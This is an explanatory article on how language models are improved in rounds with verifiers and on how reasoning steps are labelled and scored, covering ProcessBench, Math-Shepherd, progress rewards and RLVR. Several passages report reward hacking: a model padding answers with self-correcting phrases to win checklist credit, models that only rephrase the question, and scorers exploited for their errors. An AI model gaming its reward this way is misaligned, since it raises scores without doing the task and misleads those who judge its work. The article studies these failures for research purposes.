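# Defining a correct intermediate answer when language models are improved in rounds

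## Why repeated improvement needs a criterion

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one piece at a time. Developers usually improve such a model by training it on text and answers that people wrote. They can also let the model write the answers, train it on those that satisfy some rule, and repeat the process with the resulting model. Each repetition is a round. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, call the method self-improvement when the loop runs without people marking answers along the way and each round builds on the last. Their definition allows outside help, such as a separate program that checks the answers. The method is appealing partly because expert-written examples are expensive, and partly because once a model matches the experts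 in some field, their feedback carries little information for further training.

### One round for a model that solves mathematics problems

A small experiment makes the parts of a round easy to see. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) started with a four-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and 7,473 school-level word problems with known numerical answers.

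The round begins with sampling. Because the model draws from probabilities, it can write a different solution each time it is given the same problem. Zhang had it write eight per problem, about 59,800 in all. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier, the general name for whatever applies the rule, then checks the rollouts. Here it was a short program that extracted the final number and compared it with the answer key. This is an outcome check because it covers only the final answer, and an external check because the key does not come from the model. The program passed 46,836 solutions, or 78%. The last stage is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted solutions more probable. The adjusted model then begins round two by writing new solutions to the same problems.

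Zhang ran five rounds under several rules. The strictest required a correct answer and used a program to inspect the working. The program recomputed the arithmetic, checked for quantities that changed without explanation and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. Only 30,983 of the first round's solutions passed. The paper's example of what the extra checks catch is a solution that contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45.

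| Solutions that Zhang used for training | Number in round 1 | Test accuracy at start | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 7,473 | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 47,561 | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the right answer | 46,836 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the right answer and working that passes | 30,983 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

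All the runs used the same starting model and problems, yet their final scores span almost 18 points. However, the results come from a single-author preprint on easy problems, and Zhang reports that repeated evaluations differ by a point or two. The random run also had about a sixth as much training data as the answer-only run, so we can't tell how much of its decline came from the lack of a filter and how much from the lack of data. The gap between the last two rows is harder to dismiss, because the run with the stricter rule had a third fewer solutions to train on and still finished five points higher.

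Reinforcement learning replaces the yes-or-no decision with a number, the reward, and makes high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way. For each question, the model writes 16 solutions and a program checks the final answers. Each solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (ignoring a second reward for correct formatting), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing.

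DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 solutions per round, enough for 16 updates of its parameters. Training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 650 rounds, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to DeepSeek's paper, the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization".

### Two senses of "intermediate answer"

The line 9 × 5 = 50 is an intermediate answer in the ordinary sense, a step inside a solution. The whole solution is the end of the work on the word problem, but it also becomes intermediate once the verifier accepts it, because it is then material for the next round. The model version from round one is intermediate too, since it is used only to produce round two.

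A reasoning step and a new model version need different checks. A program can recompute a step such as a line of arithmetic in isolation. A new version has to be compared with the old one, using a procedure that decides whether it may take over (an acceptance gate). The most demanding gate in theory is that of the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. But steps and versions are both hard to judge because most of their value lies in what comes after them.

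### A loop without a direction

What happens if the loop has no rule at all? Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out the simplest case. Let Q be the current model, treated as a probability distribution over texts, and R its successor. R trains on text sampled from Q, under the usual objective, which penalises R whenever it gives low probability to the text in front of it. With unlimited samples the expected penalty is

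H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the current model, which measures how unpredictable its output is, and it does not depend on R. D(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far R departs from Q. It is never negative and is zero when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the current model.

Real training has finite samples and imperfect optimisation, so the successor does differ from its predecessor. Zenil and colleagues argue that such differences may be useful, neutral or harmful, and that nothing in the procedure favours useful ones. One predictable harm is a loss of diversity. In a toy version where each generation consists of N draws from the one before, diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each time. Zhang's random run looks much like this. Its first-round gain of 1.6 points was within the noise, accuracy then fell well below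 the starting level, and a measure of overlap between solutions to the same problem doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

A filter gives each answer x in the sum a weight w(x), say 1 if the final number matches the key and 0 if it does not. By the same algebra, the optimum is now the old distribution reweighted by w, so the successor reproduces whatever the filter let through, faults included. In Zhang's counts, solutions with a right answer but suspect working made up 27% of everything the model wrote in round one. The answer-only filter raised their share to 34% of the training set by removing the wrong answers.

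The direction of improvement therefore comes from w, not from the training objective. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists filters already in use: agreement with a known answer, adherence to written principles, a majority vote among samples, and the model's own verdict. Each gives the loop a direction, though not necessarily a good one. Zenil and colleagues add the condition that the criterion "must remain meaningful as the system changes". If one family of models supplies the answers, the standard and the judgement, a rising score may reflect the family's growing agreement with itself. Chess programs that learn by playing themselves avoid this problem, even though they generate all their own games, because the rules and the definition of a win stay fixed. A proof checker provides a similarly fixed standard for mathematics. Outside data can also correct a loop,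 at a rate Zenil and colleagues calculate, but a sound rule can do so even when the model wrote nearly all the training text.

The argument shows that a loop needs a criterion, but not that the criterion has to come from outside the model. Zhang's majority-vote run is evidence against that stronger claim, because it used no answer key and still finished within a point of the run that had one. The starting model already solved four in five problems, so its most common answer was usually right. The algebra cannot determine how well majority voting would work on problems the model mostly gets wrong.

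### Target and criterion

The designers of a mathematics model presumably want sound reasoning that carries over to new problems. Nobody can compute that target, so the loop applies a criterion instead, such as "the final number matches the key". The criterion agrees with the target often enough to be useful, but the two disagree on the solution with 9 × 5 = 50.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward should encourage guessing. Such a reward gives the same credit to a result that the model derived and to one that it guessed and then checked, and guessing always scores better than giving up. The paper does not test this conjecture with a controlled training run.

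Checking the steps narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Zhang's strict rule tolerates one wrong sum in five, and it passes the arithmetic if the program recognises no sums. A learned scorer can make stranger errors. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example in which the reward model scored a step 0.973 even though it required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

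Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the score on the criterion without serving the target. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a checklist score that gave credit for visible re-checking, and the average number of self-correcting phrases per answer rose from 0.9 to 25.4. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME also rose from 23% to 43%, so the gaming accompanied a real gain and would be easy to miss from the headline score alone.

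Drift is a gradual change, over rounds, in what the criterion rewards. An answer key cannot drift, but a model that grades its own work can, since every round of training also alters the grader. (Zhang uses the same word for something else, the build-up of reasoning errors from round to round.)

### Why intermediate answers are harder to judge than final ones

An answer key can be reused across solutions and rounds. Zhang used the same 7,473 known answers for all 59,800 solutions in the first round and again in each later round. A verdict on a step applies to only one solution, so the new solutions in each round need new verdicts. If each solution had four steps, that would mean about 240,000 verdicts per round. These have to come from experts or strong models, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes both as costly. The survey *Scaling Large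 Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. DeepSeek tried such models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this was partly because, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether one is correct.

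Judging the steps by the final answer works badly, though it would save checking each one. Xie and colleagues took 1,000 solutions by an eight-billion-parameter model and had another language model judge every step. Of the 388 solutions with a right answer, exactly half contained a step judged wrong. In the solutions with a wrong answer, about half the steps were judged right. A language model can misjudge steps, but *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) found a similar gap with a stricter test, which compared models' predictions of what a program would compute with an actual run. One model got 85.6% of the final values right and only 63.5% of the intermediate ones.

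Even a perfect judge of whether each step is true could not determine how useful the step is, because a true step may not help reach the answer and a later step can correct a false one. Some researchers therefore define a step's value as the probability of reaching a correct final answer from it, which they estimate by sampling many continuations, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains. This value depends on which model continues from the step, and in a loop that model changes every round.

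Later steps also inherit earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest model of this. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nothing later repairs a mistake, then a solution of t steps is flawless with probability p^t. When each step is right 98% of the time, a 20-step solution is flawless with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%, and a 35-step solution is flawless less than half the time. To get 90% of 20-step solutions flawless, each step would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

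The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) observes that real errors are not independent, and that results can be worse or better than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of additions and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that answered directly made more errors when the record contained more mistakes, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that if errors compounded uniformly, sampling several answers would produce several failures, but in practice the most common answer tends to be more accurate. Xie and colleagues' counts also suggest that errors cluster. Their solutions that reached the right answer averaged five steps, and 18.2% of those steps were wrong. If errors were independent at that rate, about 37% of the solutions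 would contain no errors, but 50% contained none.

Errors can also spread between rounds. A wrong step normally spoils only one solution, but if the verifier accepts that solution for training, the model is trained to imitate the step, and p itself may fall for every later problem of that kind. Zhang blames this for the answer-only run stalling at about 86%, and reports that the share of its right answers with sound working stayed flat or declined over the five rounds.

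## Deciding what makes a reasoning step correct

To keep wrong steps out of the training data, a verifier needs a rule for telling them from right ones. Researchers use three such rules, which define a correct step as one that is valid, one that is valuable, or one that makes progress. The same line of algebra can be correct under one rule and wrong under another.

### Validity, value and progress

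A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) writes this as a variable E(t), which is 1 if step t contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. A solution of K steps is valid only if E(t) = 0 for every step. A trained scorer can only estimate E(t), so its score r(t) is the probability it assigns to E(t) = 0, and the score of the whole solution is the product r(1) × r(2) × … × r(K).

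A step's value, the chance of reaching the right answer from there, always refers to a particular model M:

V(t) = P(M reaches the right answer, given the problem and steps 1 to t).

Progress is the change in value from one step to the next:

A(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1).

Here V(0) is M's chance of solving the problem from scratch. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls a step's progress its advantage. It resembles the advantage in DeepSeek's training, except that the baseline is the position before the step instead of the average of a group of solutions. Progress divides the credit for the result among the steps. Once the final answer is written, V is either 1 or 0, so the progress of all the steps in a successful solution adds up to 1 − V(0).

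To estimate V(t), M generates N continuations from the step, and a program counts how many (k) end in the right answer. The step's label can be the fraction k/N or, more crudely, 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose that 5 of 8 continuations succeed before the step. The table gives invented results for three possible next steps.

| Next step | Continuations that succeed | Valid? | Value (share) | "At least one" label | Progress |
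|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false step | 2 of 8 | No | 0.25 | Accept | −0.375 |
| A valid but hard step | 0 of 8 | Yes | 0 | Reject | −0.625 |
| A restatement of the problem | 5 of 8 | Yes | 0.625 | Accept | 0 |

Validity rules out only the false step. The "at least one" label accepts the false step and rejects the valid but hard one. A rule requiring a share of at least half would keep only the restatement, and one requiring positive progress would keep none of the steps. The hard step may be the key to a good proof, but M cannot use it, so both value and progress rank it below the false step.

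A yes-or-no label doesn't suit the restatement, which is true but useless. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) put such steps in a middle category, "OK", below "GOOD". They also count a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, so the valid but hard step could be labelled bad too. PRMBench, a test for step scorers described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), similarly separates errors of simplicity from errors of soundness.

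Eight continuations are also a small sample. If the true chance of success after a valid step is 10%, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9^8), and the step then gets an "at least one" label of 0. Progress is noisier because it is the difference between two estimates. The fall from 5 successes to 2 in the table is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### Labels from people

A process reward model learns one of these definitions from labelled examples. Developers usually start from an existing language model and train it to output a score at the end of each step. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the training typically treats the task as sorting steps into correct and incorrect ones. If y is the label and r the score, the penalty for a step is

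−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

A score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 when the label y is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. The formula is the same whatever y means. If y records whether a continuation succeeded, the trained scorer will predict whether continuations succeed, even if its developers describe it as a judge of correctness.

The early labels came from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a school-level math problem from GSM8K, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained incorrect information, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing the step. The second condition measures something like value, since a true statement can still commit a solution to the wrong plan. The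 team labelled the steps before the mark "correct" and the marked step and everything after it "incorrect". After dropping about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

Uesato and colleagues compared a scorer trained on the human step labels with one trained only on final answers. For the answer-trained scorer, they labeled every step by whether its solution's final answer was correct, which amounts to a value label with a single continuation. They then used each scorer to help choose among 96 solutions per problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the human step labels and 14.8% with the answer labels, so the step labels reduced errors very little on this measure. The answer-trained scorer even agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on.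 Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

The result was different on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, and released them as PRM800K. A model trained on these labels solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems and clearly outperformed one trained on outcomes.

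"Valid" has no settled meaning for steps that build on an earlier error, so each project adopts a convention. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The next lines may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number. These lines follow from the earlier ones but make false statements about the problem. Uesato and colleagues label all such steps incorrect. *ProcessBench* requires only the position of the first error. Other teams delete the later steps from the training data.

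The choice matters for models that check their own work. Suppose a later step corrects the slip by changing x to 3. The 2022 convention of Uesato and colleagues labels that step incorrect because it comes after the first mistake, whereas the instructions in *VersaPRM* allow a good step to correct an earlier one. A scorer trained under the 2022 convention could therefore learn to penalise self-correction, even when the designer wants to encourage it.

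### Labels from sampled continuations

A step's value can be estimated without annotators if the problem has a known answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step was labelled correct if at least one of them reached the known answer. They labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way.

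To check the labels, the team marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the "at least one" label agreed with the hand label 86% of the time. Sampling more continuations lowered the agreement because it made the rule more lenient. If the completer can recover from a false step with probability 0.25, at least one continuation succeeds 68% of the time with four tries, 90% with eight and 99% with sixteen. The share label doesn't have this problem, and it moved closer to the hand labels with more samples. But it settles at 0.25 for the false step in this example, and someone still has to decide whether a step with that share counts as correct.

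The label also depends on the completer. A valid step is labeled incorrect when a weak completer fails to finish the solution, and a false step is labeled correct when a strong completer repairs the error. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to their own. When they retrained the 70-billion-parameter completer without the questions that their 160 steps came from, its labels for the same steps became markedly worse.

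These labels were still useful for training. Wang and colleagues used them to reward each step of a seven-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When the rewards came from a scorer of whole solutions instead, accuracy rose to 81.8% and 31.3%. The automatic labels also worked better than PRM800K for picking the best of many answers to MATH problems. In that comparison, Wang and colleagues' data had the advantage of being four times as large and coming from models like the ones tested, whereas PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4.

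### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues argue that rewards for steps should make a model more likely to discover an answer, rather than track whether each step is valid. They say a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds the answer.

They also object to using plain value, because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. In a search that keeps only a few partial solutions at a time, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position can have a higher value than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position. Ranking by value would then keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one. Subtracting V(t − 1) removes the contribution of the earlier steps.

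Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it raises the chance of success of a separate model, which they call the prover. Using the model in training instead would add nothing, because reinforcement learning on final answers already credits each step, on average, with the progress it makes under that model. And if the model in training almost always fails, the progress measured under it is close to zero at nearly every step.

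A very strong prover is no better than a very weak one. If it can solve the problem from any position, its chance of success barely moves, whatever the step. The effect is easy to calculate for a prover that writes K solutions and always returns a right one if there is one. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − V)^K, where V is the chance for a single attempt. Take a step that raises V from 0.1 to 0.3:

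| Solutions the prover writes (K) | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover with K = 4 separates the two positions best. Setlur and colleagues saw the same pattern in searches with a two-billion-parameter model, where K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. A prover can be weaker than the model it helps. In searches with a 27-billion-parameter model, measuring progress under a nine-billion-parameter prover was more useful than measuring it under the 27-billion-parameter model itself. Their theory requires that the prover's chances of success vary enough from step to step, and that its ranking of the steps does not conflict too strongly with the ranking of the model being trained.

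The restatement from the first table is a problem in practice. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with its value under a strong prover, training produced models that only rephrased the question. Each rephrasing earned a high value because the prover could solve the problem just as well after it as before, but for the same reason its progress would have been zero.

The full reward is V(t) under the model in training plus α times A(t) under the prover, where α sets the weight of progress. In experiments on MATH with models of two and nine billion parameters, a trained scorer supplied the progress term. Final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with reinforcement learning that used a scorer of whole solutions, and training matched that baseline with about a sixth as many samples. These results support rewarding progress as a way to find right answers, but they measure only final-answer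 accuracy on one benchmark and don't show how much of the working was valid.

### Testing the labels against human judgement

ProcessBench measures how well a verifier finds the first error in a solution. Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, had 12 language models solve problems from four collections, ranging from GSM8K to the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The models broke their solutions into paragraphs inconsistently, so another model re-divided them into steps. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first error in each solution. At least three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly for lack of agreement. The final test has 3,400 cases.

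The validity of a step may not depend on a completer, but deciding whether a step is valid still takes judgement, and the experts often disagreed even when they had reference solutions. The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions kept in the test and 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors.

A verifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of two rates, where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it correctly locates the first error and b is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. A verifier that passes every solution has a = 0 and scores zero.

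The scorer from Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5 (out of 100) across the four collections, and its score fell by half between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. The best openly available process reward model at the time reached 42.1, and a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 56.5. General language models could do better when only instructed to look for errors: GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. Continuation labels are less reliable on hard problems partly because a right answer is weaker evidence that the steps are correct. The share of right answers reached with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

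These scorers differed in many ways besides their labels. The same team made a more controlled comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), where they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on labels from three sources. They labeled 860,000 solutions in two ways, first by generating eight continuations from each step and applying the "at least one" rule, and then by having a 72-billion-parameter language model judge each step. The third set of labels came from humans, through PRM800K. They tested each scorer on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks.

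| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Continuations and the model judge labelled the same solutions, so their results can be compared directly. The scorer trained on continuation labels did better on GSM8K but much worse on the hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the exact first error in 12% of flawed solutions and raised a false alarm on 46% of those without errors. The human labels are harder to compare because PRM800K contains different problems and solutions, but the scorer trained on them had the best average with less than a third of the data.

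The three sources rank in the opposite order in the last column. The differences are small, and none of the scorers beat a simple majority vote among the eight solutions, which gave 66.2%. A plausible cause of the reversal is that only final answers count when choosing from eight solutions, so a scorer gains nothing by marking down a right answer with bad working, and may do worse if it does. ProcessBench uses human verdicts on validity, which favours scorers that learned from such verdicts. The two tests define a correct step differently, so a team that reports only one is in effect adopting that test's definition.

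How to combine the step scores also depends on the definition of correctness. If each score is the probability that one step is valid, multiplying them makes sense. If each score is the chance that the solution will succeed from that step, multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. A solution whose chance of success stays at 0.5 through four steps would get a score of 0.06. Zhang and colleagues found that for scorers trained on continuations, the score of the last step alone worked better than the product or the minimum, and that the opposite held for scorers trained on judgements by people or models.

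They also tried stricter cut-offs for the continuation labels, requiring up to seven successes in eight instead of one. Stricter cut-offs performed worse on both tests. So if continuations are the only source of labels, they recommend accepting a step after a single success, even though that rule accepts the false step in the first table. Requiring more successes presumably rejects too many valid steps from which the completer often fails.

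### Repairing noisy labels and training without them

One way to reduce labelling errors is to use two imperfect labelling methods and keep only the cases where they agree. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a scorer trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Applied to a larger collection, the method produced a seven-billion-parameter scorer with an F1 of 73.5. The method requires running a large judge model on every step.

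Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked for a way to correct continuation labels using only the completer. They first measured the labels' errors by running four completers on the ProcessBench solutions, with eight continuations per step. They then compared the first step from which no continuation succeeded with the first error marked by experts. The labels sometimes placed the error too early and sometimes too late. Early marks clustered on problems that the completer seldom solved, as one would expect if it was failing after correct steps. For the more capable completers, late marks clustered on problems they usually solved. Those models could recover from the first mistake and failed only after more mistakes had accumulated.

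One correction divides the share of successful continuations by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem a quarter of the time from scratch and succeeds in 2 of 8 continuations after a step, the step is labeled 1, because there is no measured drop in the success rate. The corrected label resembles progress because it compares the chance of success after the step with an earlier chance, but it uses a ratio and takes the earlier chance from the start of the problem. A valid step still gets 0 if it is so hard to continue from that the completer never succeeds.

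Ding and colleagues apply this formula to the steps just before the first apparent error, and they leave out flawed solutions to problems that the completer rarely solves. With about 101,000 training examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these changes raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, roughly the level of a scorer trained on PRM800K. Much of the noise in continuation labels therefore seems predictable from how good the completer is, which a designer can measure with little effort.

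More recent results still favour real step labels for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several ways of training a scorer. The scorer trained on pseudo-labels, which come from a model's own outputs, did very badly on ProcessBench. The paper's own method, reasoning state propagation, beat an ordinary supervised scorer trained in the same set-up by 9.2%. But the Qwen team's scorer, which had additional large-scale step supervision, got the best overall result.

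A step scorer can also be trained without step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) cites RL Tango, a 2025 method that trains a verifier of steps directly from rewards for final outcomes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from a model trained only on verdicts about whole solutions, scored about 31 on ProcessBench, while the scorer trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. A much larger scorer of whole solutions, with 72 billion parameters, reached 38.9. Training on outcomes does teach models some ability to find wrong steps, as Uesato and colleagues saw on GSM8K, but on harder problems it has been a poor substitute for step labels.

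Formal checks are another way to judge steps for some tasks. *LeanPRM* bases its step labels on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives checks from the declared input and output types of each operation, so it doesn't need people to annotate the steps or a model to predict whether they are correct.

### Matching the definition to the use

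Validity is the right definition for auditing a solution, because an auditor wants to know whether the solution can be relied on as written, not whether a capable model would have recovered from its mistakes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a student who is given the right answer with an explanation that makes no sense may end up more confused. Validity also doesn't change when a new model replaces the completer, so auditors can compare solutions from different rounds.

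Validity is harder to apply to agents, models that act through tools instead of only writing text, because an action such as opening one file before another is neither true nor false. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of an agent's action is often not clear-cut, and that its worth has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. That leaves value and progress as the criteria for judging an agent's steps.

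Value suits search, where a program extends several partial solutions and has to decide which to abandon. Value depends on the completer, which helps here if the completer is the model that will continue the solution. If that model can't finish from the valid but hard step, more attempts from there waste computing time, even though the step is sound. However, when the search in experiments by Setlur and colleagues could keep only a limited number of partial solutions, adding progress to value gave better results than value alone, because it stopped the search from filling all its places with descendants of one good start.

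The case for progress is strongest in training. A reward on the final answer treats every step of a failed solution as equally bad, whereas progress can credit the good steps before the mistake and gives no reward for restating the question. But progress rewards any step that raises the prover's chance of success, which a lucky guess can do as well as a sound deduction. The scorer that predicts progress also makes errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of process reward models can learn to exploit such errors. Setlur and colleagues keep the final-answer reward alongside progress, which limits how much reward the model can gain from steps that don't lead to a correct answer. Neither reward tests whether a step is valid, so a designer who wants sound reasoning as well as right answers has to add a check for it.

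## Checking answers against code, proofs and known solutions

The final-answer reward that Setlur and colleagues kept alongside progress works only if someone has already solved the problem. Loops built on known answers go back to STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022. They started with a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and a collection of questions with an answer key. A round went like this:

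1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose answer matches the key.
3. Where the model was wrong, it tries again with the right answer as a hint, and the program keeps the new reasoning if it ends in that answer.
4. Fine-tuning the original model on everything kept produces the model for the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone. The check was weak, though, because each question has five options. On average, one blind guess in five passes, together with whatever reasoning came before it. In the third step the check filters out almost nothing, because the model already has the answer and can easily end on it.

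Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, keeps the check and changes the training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an example. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives the direction of each update as the average, over rollouts a to questions q, of

A(q, a) × ∇ log π(a | q).

Here π(a | q) is the probability that the model writes a, the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest, and A is the advantage. If A were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update would be a small step of fine-tuning on only the solutions with right answers, much as in STaR. DeepSeek subtracts the group's average from these scores, which also pushes the model away from wrong answers.

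RLVR also updates the model far more often. Several updates may reuse the same batch of rollouts, so by the last one the model differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. GRPO, the usual algorithm, therefore limits each update. Once a token in an accepted solution has become, say, 1.2 times as probable as when the model generated it, GRPO stops rewarding further increases. GRPO can also penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference model.

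### What each check certifies

Matching a reference answer shows that a solution's final answer is correct, provided that the reference is right and the checking program recognises equivalent answers. The steps leading to that answer may still be wrong.

Tests show only what a program does on the tested inputs. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and a model writes one that starts with 0 as the maximum and updates it whenever a number in the list is larger. The function passes every test whose list contains a positive number but fails when all the numbers are negative. The number of tests matters a lot. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) compares two test suites for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The original suite has about three tests per exercise, and a later project generated about 105 more for each.

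A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions, but the formal statement being proved may not match what its author meant. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and a theorem about differences can be true or false for that reason alone. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them, so the proof is worthless. Someone still has to read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when the same model translates the problem into Lean and proves it, because an easier statement is also easier to prove.

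A physical measurement confirms one outcome under one set of conditions, such as the yield of one chemical reaction or the running time of a program on one chip. Because of measurement noise, the candidate with the best result tends to look better than it is. If a loop measures 100 equally good candidates and the error has a standard deviation of 1%, the best-looking one will appear about 2.5% better than it is. A designer should measure the winner again before the next round builds on it.

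### Right answers that rest on wrong reasoning

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often recent models get a right answer with a false step in the working. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many fields, and left out pure recall and multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses rarer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of them. Separately, two language models debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

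Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This count depends heavily on judgement. The physicists and the debating models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author's ruling decided 16 of the 24 cases. Yeadon and colleagues counted only 2 of the 24 as having a substantive failure in the argument supporting the answer. Most of the faults in these models' solutions were therefore slips, and the 16% should not be read as a rate of lucky guessing.

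The share of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning varies widely with the model, the problems and the definition of an error. In ProcessBench, faulty reasoning was rare among right answers on GSM8K but occurred in about half of those on Omni-MATH. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports that 21 answers, 5% of those graded, were right but had an erroneous solution. Some of its questions ask whether something is possible, and a model can correctly answer "no" for a bad reason.

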